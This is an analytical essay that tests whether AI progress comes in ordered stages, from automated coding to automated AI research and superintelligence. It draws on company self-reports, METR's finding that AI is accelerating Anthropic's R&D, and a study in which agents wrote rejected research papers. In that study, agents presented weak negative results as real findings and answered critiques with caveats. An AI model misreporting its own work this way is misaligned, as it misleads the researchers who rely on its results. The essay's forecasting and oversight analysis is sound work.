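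OpenAI's order holds if we use the looser threshold for agents and the stricter one for innovators. Reasoners arrived in September 2024, agents about ten months later, and new mathematics about a year after that. The ten-month gap fits Altman's remark that reasoners would enable agents "relatively quickly", but that phrase is vague enough to fit almost any gap.

The order is less certain if we use one column throughout. An inventor who developed ideas with ChatGPT in 2023 had some help from AI, so under the looser thresholds innovators could come before both reasoners and agents. Under the stricter thresholds, the order depends on what counts as acting for a user for several days. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after playing for months, according to Planned Obsolescence. If that counts, agents came shortly before the burst of new mathematics. But mistakes matter less in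 a game than in organizing a wedding, which Cotra thinks AI is still far from being able to do. If the agent must instead run real errands for several days, AI produced new mathematics before it became a reliable agent, which is one of the combinations Manheim thought possible.

The systems that found the proofs were agents, at least in the loose sense that they took many actions towards a goal, and innovation in mathematics may depend on that ability. A defender of OpenAI's order could cite this, but innovators evidently don't need to meet the stricter threshold in OpenAI's third level.

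Even the favourable reading is weak evidence for stages. Three levels (reasoners, agents and innovators) can arrive in six orders, so a random guess would have been right one time in six. OpenAI also chose what to build, and could make its own sequence come true by working on the levels in turn. Someone who expected a smooth trend instead of stages could also have predicted that agents would come before innovators, because people already expected AI to find doing a set task easier than making a discovery.

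The forecast for Level 5 is still unresolved. AI has already produced new mathematics, so the first AI organization can no longer come before the first AI innovator in that field. But a single system could still violate the order, for example by running a grocery store without being able to invent anything. To score that fairly, someone would have to write down now how large the store must be, how long the AI must run it, and how much human help it may have.

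## A worked case: from automated coding to automated AI research

In the staged forecast with the most at stake, AI automates coding, then the rest of AI research, and then improves itself until it is far more capable than people at nearly everything. *AI 2027* puts all three steps in a single year. If each step speeds up the next, people would have the least time to react when the systems were most powerful.

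### Which steps could come in the wrong order

The AI Futures Project, which wrote that scenario, updated its forecasting model in December 2025. The model has five milestones:

- An *automated coder* can do all the coding at a leading AI company, replacing its coding staff.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* can do all of the company's AI research and development (R&D), so the company no longer needs human researchers.
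- A *superintelligent AI researcher* is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median one.
- A *top-expert-dominating AI* at least matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An *artificial superintelligence* is ahead of the best people by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

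In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Most of this order is true by definition. AI R&D includes coding, so a superhuman AI researcher is also an automated coder. If "virtually all cognitive tasks" includes AI research, the definitions also put the superhuman AI researcher before the last three milestones, and superintelligence after everything else. Only the superintelligent AI researcher and the top-expert-dominating AI could then come in either order, so the definitions allow two of the 120 possible orders.

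To make "coding before research" testable, we have to compare coding with the rest of research, such as choosing questions, designing experiments and judging results. An AI that chose experiments better than any person but wrote unreliable code would reverse the expected order. But it would reach neither of the first two milestones, so the dates on which milestones were reached would not reveal the reversal.

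Researchers made the stronger claim in advance. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers, who considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas and expected near-term automation to focus on coding. They could have been wrong, so they deserve some credit if this is what happened.

OpenAI's sequence has two steps, a research intern and then an automated AI researcher. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a *research intern* as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the first step, and it aims to reach the second by March 2028. An automated researcher that can advance the field could presumably also do a well-defined task, so this order is also nearly true by definition. OpenAI's forecast is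 the 18-month gap between the steps. This forecast will be hard to score because the definition of an intern includes no success rate and no limit on human help, and because OpenAI itself decided when it had met the goal.

Anthropic rates its R&D work on a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks in frontier AI research. (O\*NET is a database of the tasks that make up American jobs.) The levels depend on how much people still do:

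| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasionally helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person drives |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close human direction |
| 4 | Leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

These levels are bands of human involvement, so level 5 is above level 4 by definition. But a prediction about which tasks will reach level 4 first could be wrong, such as the prediction that writing code will get there before deciding which experiment to run. A single company-wide percentage can't test that prediction.

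### How one step is supposed to speed up the next

An AI that can code does part of the work of building its successor, so the successor should arrive sooner. If the successor can also do research, the one after that should arrive sooner still. People call this process *recursive self-improvement* when AI systems build better successors by themselves.

The mechanism implies a prediction about the time between stages. Suppose that, at today's pace, going from automated coding to automated research would take three years, and going from there to superintelligence would take another six. Suppose also that automated coding doubles the pace and automated research raises it to ten times today's.

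| | Coding to research | Research to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 3 years | 6 years |
| With feedback | 1.5 years | 0.6 years |

The second gap is twice as long as the first without feedback, but less than half as long with it. However, nobody knows how much work lies between two milestones, so a short gap might only mean that the next step was easy. To test the mechanism, we need either a prior estimate of the work or a direct measure of the speed of research.

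Automated coding can also speed up research only so far. If coding is 40% of the work and AI makes it instantaneous, the other 60% still has to be done, so research goes 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as fast. Automating coding alone would double the pace only if coding were half of the work. Faster coding may raise this limit by letting researchers try more ideas, but more experiments need more computing power. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and thinks computing power may become a more important constraint.

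Feedback doesn't require stages, however. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. They then take 12 months, 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on, and an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months. In practice something would stop this, such as a shortage of computing power, but growth becomes explosive without a break in the curve.

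Some researchers expect the speed-up to start before the milestones. Epoch AI notes that an "intelligence explosion" could, on some definitions, begin well before AI research is fully automated, because AI would already be helping researchers substantially. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's argument for missing this possibility. If these researchers are right, a company's pace might not change on the date it passes the automated-coder milestone.

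### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

All the figures from inside the two companies in this part are self-reported.

Until June 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of model output a day at public prices. These figures measure how much researchers use agents, not how much they benefit from them.

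OpenAI also found that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July across tasks of different lengths. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents therefore achieved fewer than half of these successes alone, and these unaided successes were an even smaller share of all tasks, since some tasks failed. If, for example, agents succeeded at 70% of these tasks and needed help with 55% of their successes, they would complete only about 32% of the tasks alone. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the analysis excludes uncertain outcomes.

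The company sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's six phases of research: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Every category grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of training runs. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output. This is weak evidence that people still do the thinking while AI does the engineering, because the share is measured in tokens and plans are short.

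Anthropic's figures rose faster. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude reached level 4 for 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

Gradual change could produce a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, even though such a rise looks like the start of a new stage. Suppose each piece of work has an underlying degree of automation, and these degrees form a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a level. The averages below are invented to match the published shares.

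| | Average level | At 3 or above | At 4 or above | At 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 2.80 | 34% | 0.8% | 0% |
| August 2026 | 3.68 | 91% | 26% | 0.4% |
| February 2027, at the same pace | 4.56 | 99.9% | 87% | 19% |

In this example, automation rises by less than one level every six months, but the share at level 4 rises sharply because the thick part of the curve reaches the cutoff. We chose the curve's average and spread to produce the good fit, so the fit is not evidence for the curve. The last row, however, is a real prediction. If nearly all the work reached level 4 by February 2027 but none reached level 5, that would suggest a barrier at full autonomy, which a stage model requires.

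The ratings are uncertain. Anthropic worked from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* adds that researchers sampled 20% of activity each week in July, and that a Claude-based agent catalogued 15,000 tasks. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk in using its own model to help measure how much its models do, as well as the lack of a standard method. The line between "close human direction" and "supervises" is also a matter of judgement, and a slightly more generous reading could move a lot of work from level 3 to level 4.

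TecnoAndroid reports that a comparison with the tasks of January 2026 found no increase in entirely new tasks done by people, which bears on whether automation merely moves people into new jobs. If the finding holds up, Claude's rising share reflects a change in who does the existing work.

### What happened when outsiders graded the research

The best independent evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It tested AI agents on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. An agent tried to answer each question in a paper of its own, which the original researchers then reviewed as they would a conference submission. These reviewers had spent months on the same problem.

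The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, credits for running experiments and access to the web. They completed all the engineering without human help. Both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Originality was the strongest category, with scores of 3 and 2 out of 4.

Most of the problems were errors of judgement. The agents proposed directions similar to the original authors', but then rejected those hypotheses based on small datasets they had hand-picked or generated artificially. They presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

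The agents also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments or starting again. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, they saw nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question, but taste is unlikely to explain scores this low. I think the more important limitation is that companies have since released stronger models. The results are good evidence of a gap between engineering and open-ended research in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence that the gap will last.

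Kirgis and colleagues explain why getting a paper accepted is too weak a test of automated research. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second attempt. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. Under this test, AI would have automated research before coding. In 2025, a system called AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for blind review at a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

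### Whether research has already sped up

Evidence on the feedback itself arrived in November 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the doubling is relative to the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. It also reports that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to R&D and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This is an outside judgement, unlike the companies' own figures, but readers can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, including the analysis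 of bottlenecks.

The speed-up came before either milestone. According to Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A company can therefore get much of the benefit while people still make the important decisions, as METR had warned in its earlier review. The gap between automated coding and automated research may be short simply because much of the acceleration happens before coding is fully automated.

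How fast progress appears also depends on which models we count. thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes the acceleration visible. The ECI's nearly straight line since 2024 may therefore have hidden a change inside the companies. *AI 2027*'s predictions about AI's effect on research speed were also among its worst graded for 2025, but thezvi now considers that effect several months ahead of the scenario.

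### Separate steps or uneven progress

The case for separate steps rests on the clean split in Kirgis and colleagues' results. The agents did all of the engineering but failed twice at the research, and a model from another company failed in the same ways. Owen's interviewees had expected the split at this point two years earlier. People still set the priorities at OpenAI, and Anthropic reports no fully autonomous work in any area. Someone who believes in the steps could add that even a doubling of the pace doesn't show that AI has begun to do research, because faster engineering alone could explain it.

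The case for uneven progress is that AI is making progress in research before it has mastered coding. We shouldn't see this if coding had to come first. Agents still need help with most of the half-day tasks they complete, but AI at least collaborates on over 90% of Anthropic's R&D work, and the use of agents at OpenAI grew in every category. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study also showed some research ability. They understood the questions and proposed sensible directions, but failed at specific things, such as knowing when to start over.

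The split may not even be between coding and research. Another possibility is that AI does well wherever a computer can check the result:

| | Easy to check automatically | Hard to check automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Reproducing published results: from about 20% success in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later | Half-day tasks at OpenAI: most successes needed human help |
| Research | Speeding up the training of a small language model: agents beat the human baseline, according to the developer | Answering an open research question: the original authors rejected both papers |

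The first entry comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes results on CORE-Bench, a test of whether a model can rerun a study from its code and data. The table is rough, since OpenAI's tasks include some that are easy to check, but the two columns differ at least as sharply as the two rows. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites another case that fits the columns better than the rows. AI systems can predict which of two research ideas will score higher on a benchmark, in some cases better than human experts, even though picking promising ideas is supposed to be the last part of research to be automated.

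If checking is what matters, "automated coder" and "automated researcher" are the wrong stages, because AI would take over the checkable parts of both jobs before the rest of either. A forecaster who waited for coding to be fully automated before worrying about research would be using the wrong indicator.

Bad code isn't why the two papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed, so a model that was better only at coding would probably have failed too. Anthropic calls the ability to reproduce research a prerequisite for original research, and that seems right, since nobody can test an idea without running an experiment. But the agents already met this requirement. The only remaining link between the steps is speed, because better coding agents help *people* build a model with better judgement sooner.

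I think uneven progress on several abilities at once describes this case better than ordered stages do. Engineering is clearly ahead of open-ended research, which supports the claim that coding will be automated first. But I see no good evidence that research had to wait for coding, or that the pace changes when a milestone is reached. I am only moderately confident in this, because the best evidence for the gap between engineering and research is two papers, and the best evidence for the speed-up is partly secret.

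### What independent data would decide it

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the extent of AI R&D automation and its effects on progress and oversight. They did not design the metrics to test for stages, but several would give different results under the two readings.

| Metric | If the steps are separate | If progress is uneven but simultaneous |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on tests of R&D skills | Choosing ideas stays flat until coding is nearly complete | Both improve throughout, at different speeds |
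| AI alone compared with people and mixed teams | People add nothing in coding while still adding a lot in research | People's contribution shrinks in both |
| How researchers spend their time | Coding time disappears first, then time spent on decisions | Time shrinks on the checkable parts of every phase |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Close to none until AI has automated coding | Grows alongside coding |

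The first metric needs new tests, because current ones mostly cover software engineering, and a coding-only benchmark can't show whether research is improving too. The second metric would be the most convincing, since it compares performance directly, but recruiting skilled people and running matched trials is expensive. Results also depend on the participants' skill, so a trial with junior engineers might make AI look closer to replacing researchers than it is.

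Staff surveys are cheaper and less reliable. Chan and colleagues include researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, and companies already collect these. But METR found that Anthropic's survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing. In earlier research, METR had also found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Software that records how researchers spend their time would avoid relying on their memory, but it raises privacy problems.

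Other metrics also provide evidence about the feedback. If AI is speeding up research, the computing power needed to reach a fixed score should fall faster each year than it did before, by more than extra staff and experiments can explain. The share of R&D spending that goes to computing power instead of people should rise as AI replaces labour, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive, so it is weak evidence by itself.

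Companies hold most of this information. Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders could start by using public sources to estimate the number of researchers and the use of computing power. They also suggest that governments could collect more sensitive figures in confidence and publish industry totals. Those totals would help answer the question of speed, but we need results for separate tasks to answer the question of order.

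Outside evaluators with access to several companies could rate each of the sixty-odd tasks on Epoch AI's list every quarter, using the same written rules and without relying on the company's own model. They would have to publish the rating for each task, at least in broad groups. We could then count how often a task from the "decide" phase reached level 4 before one from the "build" phase, and compare that with what we would expect if the phases made no difference. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. It also warns that future systems may do research in ways that don't resemble human work, so the evaluators would need to record tasks that appear or disappear.

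OpenAI's deadline of March 2028 is a natural date for a second test. Before then, independent researchers could collect a few dozen unpublished papers, fix the budget and the amount of human help, and agree on the score that counts as a pass. They could include some projects where a computer can check the answer and some where only an expert can. They would give each new model the same papers, replacing any that had since been published. If models began to pass both kinds of project at about the same time, soon after they stopped needing help with code, the three-step forecast would look much stronger.
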